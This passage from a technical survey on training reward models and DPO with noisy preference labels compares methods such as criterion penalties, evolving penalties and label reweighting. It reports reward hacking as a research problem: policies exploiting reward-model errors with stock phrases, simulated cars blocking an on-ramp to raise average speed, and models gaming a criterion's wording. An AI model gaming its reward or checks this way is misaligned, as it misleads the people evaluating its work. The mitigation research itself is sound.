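Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several judgements per pair of responses, using each response's share of the votes as the label. For a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% with the Bradley-Terry model to 80.4% with thresholds based on scores from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but accuracy on PPE-P, a second benchmark, fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8% on RewardBench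 and from 60.9% to 61.4% on PPE-P.

The reward models with thresholds also worked better in reinforcement learning. When the reward models predicted an average and a spread without thresholds, the language model soon learned to exploit their errors, and its output got worse. Using only half of the threshold labels made little difference to accuracy on RewardBench.

Like the gold responses in Triple Preference Optimization, the threshold labels are extra data. They come from a capable outside model, and the standard reward models in the comparison didn't have them. Training a Bradley-Terry model on both the preference pairs and the same outside scores would show how much of the gain comes from modelling disagreement and how much from the extra data.

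### Poor references and extra comparisons

If the eight anchors stay fixed, the language model may eventually beat all of them reliably. Every response then earns the same reward, so the rewards no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones. Replacing the anchors with newer responses would restore the differences, but Wang and colleagues argue against doing this continuously, because the training target would keep changing as better anchors lowered the reward for the same response.

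Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, and that performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256. They suspect that a very large set contains many similar anchors, whose comparisons add little information.

The ranking of two responses can also depend on how often a third appears in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two types of user who prefer different responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even though the users' preferences stay the same. A developer who adds reference comparisons to the training set could therefore change a ranking without correcting any label.

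Comparing responses with anchors can take more comparisons than comparing them with each other. Ranking eight responses against eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, whereas comparing the eight with each other takes 28. With eight responses, anchors save comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors. Wang and colleagues report that training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 without, a difference that the number of comparisons can't explain.

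With human annotators, the extra judgements are usually the main expense. Checking 1,000 pairs against a reference takes 2,000 judgements on top of the original 1,000. At a flip rate of 30%, reversing the labels that form circles makes the dataset as informative as about 323 clean labels, by the earlier rule. Collecting all 3,000 judgements on different pairs would make it as informative as 480. Like majority voting, the check is therefore best kept for when prompts are scarce, or for pairs that a detector has already flagged.

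A developer can reduce the cost by comparing many responses to the same prompt with one reference, R. Eight responses then take only eight judgements. But if annotators misjudge R, perhaps because they miss an error in it, the same mistake can affect all eight comparisons.

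## Penalising responses that fail explicit criteria

A preference label records which response the annotator preferred but not why. In the tablet example, training on the label rewards the wrong dose time along with the friendly tone. A developer can often specify in advance which errors would make an answer unacceptable, such as a wrong time or a broken length limit, and have a language model check for them. A criterion penalty then lowers the reward for each failure, regardless of what the reward model learned from the labels.

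### When a penalty reverses a ranking

The simplest version is

corrected reward = learned reward − w × number of violations

where w is the weight of one violation. Suppose response B is better but the reward model scores response A higher. If r is the learned reward and v the number of violations, A's lead after the correction is

[r(A) − r(B)] − w × [v(A) − v(B)]

The order reverses when the weighted difference in violations exceeds the reward gap:

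w × [v(A) − v(B)] > r(A) − r(B)

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.4, but only A fails a criterion. A penalty weight of 1 lowers A to 1.0, which puts B ahead. A weight of 0.5 lowers A only to 1.5, so A still wrongly ranks first. If A failed two criteria, a weight of 0.5 would be enough. A failure that both responses share cancels out. The baseline subtraction in contrastive rewards cancels out in the same way, although it is also called a penalty.

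The right penalty weight depends on the size of the reward gaps, which random label flips shrink. In the earlier example, a true gap of 0.85 became 0.32. If the better response has one minor violation, a weight of 0.5 leaves it ahead with the true gap but behind with the shrunken one.

A penalty can therefore break correct rankings as well as repair wrong ones. Suppose it repairs 60% of misranked pairs and breaks 10% of correctly ranked ones. If the reward model misranks 25% of pairs, the new rate is

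0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 17.5%

If the reward model misranks only 5% of pairs, the same penalty raises the rate to 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 11.5%. The penalty reduces errors only if the reward model misranks more than one pair in seven. The relevant error rate is the one on the responses that the penalty will apply to. This may be much higher late in reinforcement learning than on an ordinary test set, because the language model has by then learned to write what the reward model overrates.

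### Reward, training loss or data

The formula above changes the reward without changing the reward model. It can correct an error whatever its cause, but a judge has to check every new response.

A developer can instead add the penalty to the reward model's training loss, where it can offset the label's effect. If the model scores A 0.6 above B, a label that prefers A widens the gap with a slope of 0.354. Adding w times A's lead to the loss reverses the update if w is above 0.354. With w = 0.7, training on this label alone would settle with B ahead by 0.85. This removes the need for a judge after training, but any mistake in the criteria becomes part of the learned scores.

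Filtering applies the criteria before training, to decide which preference pairs to use. It requires one pass through the dataset, but it can't prevent the model from learning bad behaviour from the pairs that remain.

### Penalties written during training

A fixed list covers only the faults that someone thought of beforehand. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model write new penalties as faults appear. Their method, Dynalize, runs alongside reinforcement learning:

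1. Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses to 16 prompts, together with their reward scores.
2. It looks for faults in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, since training is reinforcing those.
3. If a fault turns up under at least two prompts, GLM 5.2 describes it in terms that a judge can check on a single response. Each round adds at most one penalty.
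4. A smaller model checks every new response against the current list, and each match costs 0.5 points.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply and writing short stories. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the replies, and another trained on human preferences between stories scored the stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

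| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Counselling replies averaged more than four of the listed faults without penalties, compared with fewer than two with them.

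GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations. The method led by 0.46 and 0.64 points on their scores, compared with 0.45 on GLM 5.2's, so the gain there doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge.

It is less clear how much of this repairs the effect of wrong labels, because the researchers did not flip any labels or trace the faults to particular ones. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and a psychologist who preferred it may have been right. It became a problem when reinforcement learning turned a small advantage into a habit. The penalty also lowers the scores of good replies that open that way. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations, so while several of them are active, one short lecture can lower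 a reply's score by more than 0.5 points.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which a high-scoring response without listed faults was preferred to one with at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. Accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. During reinforcement learning against the retrained model, scores on the counselling benchmark still rose and then fell, though mostly because of different faults. This is a good argument for watching what the language model writes, although a penalty can then be added only after the fault has begun to spread.

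### Correcting a written reward with trusted labels

A criterion penalty lets the criteria overrule the labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does the reverse, using preference labels to find where a hand-written reward is wrong. One task is to control a fleet of self-driving cars on a motorway. The hand-written reward is the average speed of traffic, and the cars learn to keep it high by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody can join.

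Their method keeps the written reward h and learns a correction c, so that the final reward is h + c. The training loss has three parts:

loss = pairwise loss on h + c
+ λ₁ × average of [c(chosen)² + c(rejected)²], where h agrees with the label
+ λ₂ × average of c(chosen)², where h disagrees with the label

The pairwise loss makes the final reward fit the labels. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the written reward, h, already ranks a pair as the label does, and the λ₂ term matters when the two conflict. If h gives A 2.0 and B 1.4 but the label ranks B higher, training could fit the label by raising B or lowering A. The method tends to lower A because raising B adds to the loss and lowering A doesn't. A correction of −1 lowers A's score as much as one violation with a weight of 1 would, without anyone having to name the violation.

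This suits written rewards that are too generous to some unforeseen behaviour. Both weights shrink over successive rounds, so the method can still recover when the written reward is too harsh.

In each round, the researchers compared the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a fixed reference policy. They tested the method on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small grid world, using labels simulated from a known true reward. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from labels alone, on all four tasks. On every task except traffic, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round.

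The method offers little protection against flipped labels, because the loss treats the label as correct wherever it conflicts with the written reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the simulated annotators noisier in the grid world, increasing the noise setting by 10% did no harm, but doubling it lowered performance. With the setting doubled, annotators who would have labelled a given comparison correctly 90% of the time did so only 75% of the time. The method also failed to reach near-optimal results when the starting reward was a random network, so the written reward must contain some useful information. None of these experiments involved a language model, for which a written reward would be much harder to produce.

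### Keeping labels that the criteria support

A developer who fully trusts neither the labels nor the criteria can rely on the pairs where they agree. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for image-generation models. If a picture follows the prompt well but has poor detail, a single label favouring the whole picture also rewards the poor detail. The paper's method, Semi-DPO, keeps the label when several measures of quality support it and treats the pair as unlabelled when they conflict.

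Semi-DPO uses five existing reward models as its measures, covering qualities such as appearance and match to the prompt. All five agreed with the human label on 176,999 of the 851,293 pairs, or about 21%. The method first trains an image model with DPO on those pairs, then uses that model to label the rest and keeps only the confident labels. The image model builds a picture by removing noise step by step, and its label for a pair can differ between early and late steps, so Semi-DPO labels each step separately.

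Most of the other 79% of labels could be correct. If five independent measures each agreed with correct labels 73% of the time, all five would agree with only 21% of those labels. Treating the rest as unlabelled therefore discards many correct human judgements, including some on hard pairs, as filters that don't use criteria also do.

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports mixed gains for Semi-DPO over ordinary DPO. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions, the score rose from 43.00 to 47.31 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 58.02 to 58.41 for the larger SDXL. On another benchmark, which uses complex prompts, SDXL did worse with Semi-DPO in four of seven categories, including colour and texture.

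Using five measures instead of two to choose the clean pairs raised the ImageReward score from 0.417 to 0.563. But ImageReward was one of the three measures added, so the data had been selected partly by the same measure used to score the result. On MPS, which was not used in the selection, the score rose from 10.399 to 10.554.

A filter can also ask whether a pair differs mainly in one stated criterion. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, generate responses for a criterion such as "cite primary sources" and score each twice, once for the criterion and once for overall quality by a judge that can't see the criterion. They drop a prompt unless responses that meet the criterion also tend to score higher overall. For each remaining pair they compute

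attribution ratio = criterion gap / larger of (criterion gap, overall gap)

If the responses differ by 2 points on the criterion and 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that something else explains most of the overall difference. The method keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6. It would reject a pair in which a well-sourced answer won mainly because it was much better written.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 of these synthetic pairs scored 68.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 66.5 after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs. The two sets contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

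### When combined criteria misrank a pair

When a developer takes a plain average of scores on more than one criterion, the worse response can rank first even if the judge assesses every criterion correctly. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, trace this to differences in how strongly a judge's scores respond to each criterion. Their judge scores a criterion by the log-probability of answering "yes" minus that of answering "no". The reward gain of a criterion is its average score on responses that meet it minus its average score on those that don't. A judge may answer more confidently about a word limit than about tone, so the word limit has a larger gain and affects the ranking more, despite equal weights.

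Suppose response A meets two criteria with gains of 10 each, response B meets one with a gain of 25, and an unmet criterion scores 0. A meets more criteria, but its average is 20/3 = 6.7 and B's is 25/3 = 8.3. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two such averages into three parts:

difference = base signal + imbalance + residual

The base signal, here 15/3 = 5, is what A's lead would be if every criterion had the average gain. The imbalance, here −6.7, is the effect of the unequal gains. The residual, here zero, covers scores that depart from the judge's usual level. The three terms sum to −1.7, so B wins.

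Unequal gains don't always do harm, since the better response may be the one that meets the high-gain criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, the averages correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs where the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% of pairs where it favoured the worse one.

Fan and colleagues used the true answers to rescale every criterion to the same gain, and the rankings got worse. The share of prompts with every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B, and from 37.0% to 22.0% for a stronger judge on a harder dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion.

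Their own remedy limits extreme scores. It splits all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. In the example, the medians are 0 and 10, so B's 25 becomes 10 and A's total of 20 beats B's 10.

Clipping had a modest effect on individual pairs. Across two judges and two datasets, it fixed the rankings of 74 pairs and broke 35 that had been correct. It fixed 58 and broke 24 where the imbalance worked against the better response, and fixed 16 and broke 11 where the imbalance helped. Based on the reported accuracies, the plain averages had misranked about 458 of 6,892 judgements, so clipping fixed 16% of the errors and broke 0.5% of the correct rankings, reducing the misranking rate from 6.6% to 6.1%.

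Reinforcement learning showed a larger gain. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on plain averages and 52.2 after training on clipped averages, with the trained scores averaged over three runs. In the ranking tests, though, the "better" response is the one that meets more criteria, so those tests can't show whether people would agree.

Dynalize uses yes-or-no verdicts, which give every violation the same weight. Used alone, such verdicts produce many ties, and with Mistral-7B they ranked every response correctly for only 31.4% of prompts. Dynalize avoids most ties because it also uses the reward model's score, which separates responses with the same number of violations.

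### Dropping criteria that point the wrong way

Even well-combined criteria can measure the wrong things. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracts criteria from human preference pairs by asking a language model how the two responses differ, then merges thousands of suggestions into about 20. Its first version favoured criteria on which the responses often differ, such as length. But the longer response may win only about half the time, in which case telling a judge to consider length does not help it predict which response people prefer.

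They therefore score both responses in each pair on every criterion, and keep a criterion only if the chosen response scores higher often enough. This raised the judges' average accuracy at predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6% across four datasets, three judges and two ways of presenting the criteria. The best competing set of criteria reached 68.7%. With the smallest judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, the selected criteria did worse than no criteria.

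Selecting criteria by the labels also exposes the selection to label errors. Random flips pull a criterion's recorded success rate towards one half, which may put a useful criterion below the cut-off. A shared bias is worse. If annotators favour long, flawed answers, a criterion that checks the facts will seem to pick the wrong answer on those pairs, and the method may drop the criterion that could correct the labels. Roy and colleagues say the method is not intended for criteria meant to override preferences, such as safety rules. A developer who wants to correct a known bias in the labels should also exempt the criteria that address it from selection.

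### Judge errors and loopholes

Baldo and colleagues object that a list of criteria rewards only what it includes. This is a strong objection to replacing the reward model with a list, since much of what makes a story or a counselling reply good is hard to specify. It is a weaker objection to a penalty, because the reward model still scores everything else. If no criterion covers a fault, the penalty just leaves the misranking uncorrected.

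False alarms are a greater danger for a penalty, and they become more likely as the list of criteria grows. If a judge wrongly flags a good response on 2% of criteria, independently, a list of 20 will penalise about a third of good responses. A small weight limits the harm. With a weight of 0.5, one false alarm can reverse a ranking only if the score gap is below 0.5, where the Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-scoring response at most a 62% chance of winning. But a weight this small can't correct a confident misranking unless the worse response fails several criteria. A developer might reserve large weights for criteria that the judge applies reliably, such as a word limit or a calculation.

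Language models can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. Roy and colleagues measured this risk by having one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its intent. On average, 46.4% of these attempts scored at least 7 out of 10 and passed a separate check that they were real exploits. Rewriting the criteria, for instance by naming behaviour that earns no credit, reduced this rate to 36.0% with little loss of agreement between judges. Rewrites that caused a larger loss of agreement reduced it to 29.9%. These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the checking model identified.

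The tablet prompt shows how much a criterion's wording matters. A model can satisfy "answers in one sentence" by joining four sentences with semicolons. A response that gives 3 pm and 10 pm passes "gives the next two times" but fails "each time is 8 hours after the one before", which requires the judge to do the calculation that the annotator skipped.

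## How the corrections compare in experiments

A paper that proposes a correction usually reports a test in which the new method does best. These tests differ in models, data, the share of labels flipped and scoring, so a five-point gain in one can't be compared with a ten-point gain in another. Papers that compare several methods on the same flipped labels are more informative.

### The standard flip test

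Researchers take a preference dataset, swap the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of the training pairs, usually 10–40%, and train a model with each method on the result. They leave the test labels unchanged. They then measure how often each model ranks the test pairs correctly, or how often a judge prefers its responses to those of a comparison model.

An advantage of this design is that the researchers know which labels they flipped, so they can check whether a method gives those labels less weight. They can also train on the original labels to see how much of the lost performance a correction recovers.

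But random flips are unusually easy to correct. They affect obvious pairs as often as near ties, follow no pattern that a model could learn, and don't change the majority preference at any flip rate below one half. The researchers who add the flips also know the rate and can give it to methods that need it, which a developer with real labels can't do.

The stated flip rate also ignores errors already in the dataset. If a share ε₀ of the original labels is wrong and researchers flip a random share δ of all labels, then

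total flip rate = ε₀ + (1 − 2ε₀) × δ

With 25% of the original labels wrong, flipping 20% of labels at random raises the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. The "0%" condition therefore has a 25% error rate, and a correction tuned only to the added flips assumes too low a rate.

### Five methods on the same flipped labels

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr.DPO, 2024) is a common baseline. It weights each pair in proportion to exp(−loss / β′), where β′ is a setting, so a label counts for less when it conflicts with the model's current ranking.

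*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO). Before each update, GAPO briefly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in the batch. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose own gap shrinks most.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, which are words or word fragments. It lowers the weight at positions where the language model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response's token than to the chosen response's token.

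*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model's structure rather than its treatment of labels. The method builds each reward as a sum of non-negative features and pushes most of them towards zero so that the model relies on fewer superficial cues.

PACMR-DPO, from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026), trains a small network to set each pair's weight. The training objective is to keep the language model's preference between two responses the same when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back.

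The table compares each new method with plain training and whichever older corrections the researchers included. "Accuracy" is the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. "Win rate" is the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model, excluding ties. "Net lead" is the percentage of comparisons won against plain DPO minus the percentage lost. Scores are comparable only within a row.

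| Paper | Model and data | Flips | Score | Plain | Smoothed | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | 20% random | Accuracy | 62.9 | – | – | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| | | 40% random | Accuracy | 57.0 | – | – | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| | | 20% by length | Accuracy | 54.3 | – | – | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| | | 40% by length | Accuracy | 52.0 | – | – | 44.9 | 52.0 |
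| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaFarm | 30% random | Win rate | 56.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaFarm | 30% random | Win rate | 46.3 | 46.9 | 50.4 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| | Probably Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | 40% random | Win rate | 53.4 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| | | 40% by reward gap | Win rate | 53.5 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| Duan and colleagues | Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | 25% | Accuracy | 66.0 | 65.7 | – | – | 71.8 |
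| | Same, 400,000 pairs | 25% | Accuracy | 69.5 | 68.5 | – | – | 74.4 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, summaries | 40% random | Net lead | 0 | −14.8 | +41.1 | +36.5 | +49.5 |
| | Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | 20% random | Net lead | 0 | −20.8 | +25.3 | +40.1 | +44.9 |
| | | 40% random | Net lead | 0 | −9.3 | +22.1 | +23.6 | +24.0 |

When labels are flipped at random, robust DPO and Dr.DPO beat plain DPO in every row that includes them. The new methods also beat plain training, but their leads over the older corrections are often too small to trust. On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, for example, the leads of robust DPO, Dr.DPO and PACMR-DPO over plain DPO are within two points of each other, but each lead has a margin of error of about five points from sampling 800 prompts.

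PACMR-DPO's advantage also depends on how confident the model must be before its judgment is used. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, its net lead was 44.5, 47.6 or 34.3 points depending on this threshold, compared with 44.4 for Dr.DPO. When Qu and colleagues replaced the trained network with the fixed weight σ(gap), which is Dr.DPO's weight when β′ is 1, the results on summaries were nearly the same as Dr.DPO's. The trained network gave a clear improvement on summaries only when 40% of labels were flipped.

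PORT's results on HH-RLHF come from 100 test prompts. With 40% random flips, a safety classifier rated 53 of PORT's responses safe and 48 of Dr.DPO's, a difference well within the margin of error. The win rates add little evidence because, across all the HH-RLHF results, methods with the same safety rate have win rates within 0.6 points of each other, which is surprisingly close for separate judgements. The AlpacaFarm results are more reliable because they average three training runs. PORT clearly led there on Llama-2-7B, but on Qwen3-4B it was level with SamS (53.8% win rate), a method that selects which pairs to train on in each batch.

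The safety measure can also give useless answers a good score. Given a test prompt about how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, the PORT-trained model wrote a long, irrelevant account of Mother's Day and a trip to a winery. The classifier counted this answer as harmless.

### Flips that follow a pattern

In their second test, Cho and colleagues flipped labels based on response length, so that the training data favoured shorter responses. With 10% of labels flipped this way, Dr.DPO ranked 62.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.7% for plain DPO. At 20%, plain DPO did better, with 54.3% to Dr.DPO's 49.2%. At 40%, Dr.DPO's accuracy fell to 44.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

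The weighting formula suggests why. When β′ is 1, a pair's weight is proportional to σ(gap). The slope of the DPO loss is σ(−gap), so the pull of each label is proportional to

σ(gap) × σ(−gap)

The gradient is the same size at a gap of 2 as at a gap of −2, so training always moves the gap in the direction that most similar labels favor, as it does under the sigmoid loss. This helps when 60 of 100 similar labels are correct, but when 60 are flipped, the gap keeps growing in the wrong direction. Under plain DPO, it would stop at 0.41.

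Flips chosen by length can easily create such a majority. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs, and every flip falls on those pairs. An overall flip rate of 40% then reverses 80% of their labels. A model that learned to always prefer the shorter response would rank about half of the test pairs correctly, which is close to the 52.0% that both plain DPO and GAPO scored at the 40% flip rate.

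GAPO held up better than Dr.DPO at every flip rate, but its lead over plain DPO disappeared at 40%. The scores also seem to vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the flips. Plain DPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%, and more errors should not improve the score.

Zhu and colleagues tested label flips that depend on the reward gap. Each label was correct with probability σ(α × true gap), so most errors fell on close pairs. A smaller α makes the simulated annotator less consistent. At an overall flip rate of 40%, plain DPO's win rate was almost the same as with random flips, but every correction in the table improved on it by less. Robust DPO's lead over plain DPO shrank from 5.0 points to 1.8, Dr.DPO's from 8.4 to 5.0, and PORT's from 12.5 to 9.0.

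These errors are probably harder to correct because a wrong label on a near tie looks much like a right one. The theory behind PORT has the same limit. When α is 1, the labels vary exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and reweighting brings no benefit. The theory predicts an improvement only when annotators are less consistent than the Bradley-Terry model implies.

### Where plain training did as well

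Label smoothing has the weakest record. When Duan and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs with 25% of the labels flipped, the smoothed reward model was less accurate than the plain one on all four test sets. With 40,000 pairs, smoothing lowered accuracy on two test sets and raised it on the other two, including from 61.1% to 65.8% on RewardBench.

Studies disagree on whether smoothing helps DPO. Qu and colleagues found that conservative DPO, the smoothed version, did worse than plain DPO on both tasks at every flip rate. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between responses instead of an ever wider one, also did worse every time. Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaFarm by 3.7 points but made no clear difference for Qwen3-4B. In their experiments, IPO performed about as well as plain DPO.

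With 40% of the summary labels flipped, judges preferred conservative DPO to plain DPO in 11% of comparisons, preferred plain DPO in about 26%, and rated the rest as ties. Conservative DPO's label smoothing limits the reward gap, so its model may have changed less during the single pass through the data. A longer run or a smaller β might have given a different result, so Qu's comparison doesn't show whether the method is poor or needed different settings.

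*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) offers another explanation, which is that a model can predict preferences more accurately and still write worse responses. Its example has 100 possible actions whose reward rises steadily from first to last. The training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions, and each pair's label is the probability that one action beats the other. Conservative DPO fitted these probabilities well, but its most probable action was in the low-reward cluster, because that action was common in the data. Plain DPO treats every preference as certain, so it exaggerated the rewards enough to move the model towards the better actions.

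This is a toy problem, but it shows why a correction that restores the right reward gaps need not improve the output. In flip tests, a large gain in ranking accuracy can bring a much smaller gain in win rate, as it did with Flipping-Aware DPO.

Some results also suggest that differences between training runs are large enough to hide the effect of flipped labels. Duan and colleagues tested a reward model called GRM, which keeps training on text generation while it learns to score. With 400,000 pairs, Gemma-2B's accuracy under GRM on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs was 73.2% with the original labels and 75.3% with a quarter of them flipped. Accuracy also rose on two of the three other test sets. Flipping labels at random should not help, so the runs probably differed in some other way. With the flipped labels, GRM scored slightly higher than the new method, which reached 74.4%.

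### Errors in the test labels

A flip test corrupts only the training labels, but the test labels contain errors too. Let a be the share of pairs that a model really ranks correctly and ε the flip rate of the test labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the earlier formula for agreement between two annotators gives

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × a + ε × (1 − a)

With 25% of the test labels flipped, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores

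0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

A perfect model would score 75%. Running the formula backwards gives

a = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In Cho and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF with no added label flips, plain DPO scored 63.3% and GAPO scored 66.8%. If a random quarter of the test labels were wrong, the true accuracies would be about 77% and 84%, so the measured lead of 3.5 points would correspond to a true lead of 7. Detecting a lead that label noise has halved takes about four times as many test pairs.

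Independent errors in the test labels narrow the measured gap between good and bad methods, but the better method still scores higher on average. Errors that the training and test labels share can put the worse method ahead. Suppose annotators wrongly prefer a long, flawed answer in a quarter of all pairs and label the rest correctly. A model that copies them perfectly scores 100% on test pairs they labelled but is right on only 75% of them. A model that is right on 90% of every kind of pair scores only 70% on the same test.

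This problem affects any test set drawn from the same source as the training data. A correction that removed a real bias from HH-RLHF would lose accuracy on HH-RLHF's test pairs where annotators showed the same bias. Separately built benchmarks help, particularly those with checkable answers. Noisy test labels could partly explain why collaborative reward modelling gained far more on RewardBench than on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, but if 25% of the HH-RLHF test labels were flipped, correcting them would only double the HH-RLHF gain.

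Win rates depend on the judge rather than on the recorded labels. If the judge is a language model with the same bias toward long answers as the annotators, a policy that learned that bias will get a high win rate. A few hundred test pairs relabelled by careful experts would be better evidence than another large set of ordinary labels.

### Gains on labels that nobody flipped

The simplest way to test a correction on natural errors is to train on the original labels. Several of the new methods gain about as much in this test as they do when researchers flip some of the labels.

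| Method and test | Gain, original labels | Gain, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| GAPO over plain DPO, HH-RLHF accuracy | 3.5 | 2.8 (40% random) |
| GAPO over SimPO, Mistral-7B win rate | 3.6 | 2.7 (20% random) |
| Non-negative over plain reward model, Unified-Feedback accuracy | 5.4 | 5.8 (25%) |
| Non-negative over plain reward model, RewardBench accuracy | 8.0 | 6.5 (25%) |

The Mistral-7B models were trained on UltraFeedback's machine-generated labels, and the figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last two rows are for Gemma-2B with 40,000 pairs.

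As with the sigmoid loss, the gains on the original labels could come from correcting existing errors or from better training in general. If they came mainly from correcting flipped labels, we would expect them to grow as researchers flip more labels, at least until the labels carry too little information.

The weights GAPO assigns are evidence for the more general explanation. With 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. So about 70% of the lowest-weighted pairs had correct labels. By the earlier rule, 1,000 pairs are equivalent to 360 clean labels, and dropping the lowest-weighted fifth would reduce that to about 340. GAPO only reduces the weight of such pairs, but a detector this weak is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

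PACMR-DPO separates correct labels from flipped ones better on some datasets than on others. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely separated them.

PORT's gain may come partly from a change that has nothing to do with wrong labels. Its token weights are

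weight = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × rank difference)

and the rank difference lies between −1 and 1, so every weight falls between 1.11 and 2.02. A constant weight of 1.5 would be the same as running plain DPO with β = 0.15 instead of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 for all the DPO-based methods, so a comparison with plain DPO at 0.15 would show how much the differences between tokens contribute.

Another way to study natural errors is to test for a known bias. Duan and colleagues used difficult pairs from RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the plain reward model and 0.12 for the non-negative one. But weakening the bias across the whole set of responses did little to correct the order within pairs. Accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the non-negative model still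 scored the worse response higher nearly two times in three.

### Larger models and full reinforcement learning

The models in the main table have 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that PORT helped Llama-2-7B more than Qwen3-4B because the larger model memorises more noise. The two models also differ in age and training data, so size may not be the reason.

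Gains tend to be smaller for models that are already strong. On the original UltraFeedback labels, GAPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 exceeded plain DPO's by 8.9 points for Mistral-7B but by 3.6 points for Gemma-2-9B. When Duan and colleagues used the non-negative method to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model further on carefully curated data, its RewardBench score rose from 93.1 to 93.6. That model had little room to improve, and the extra training itself could account for some of the gain. The 70-billion-parameter reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained on ordinary human labels, also gained only about a point from the scaled loss.

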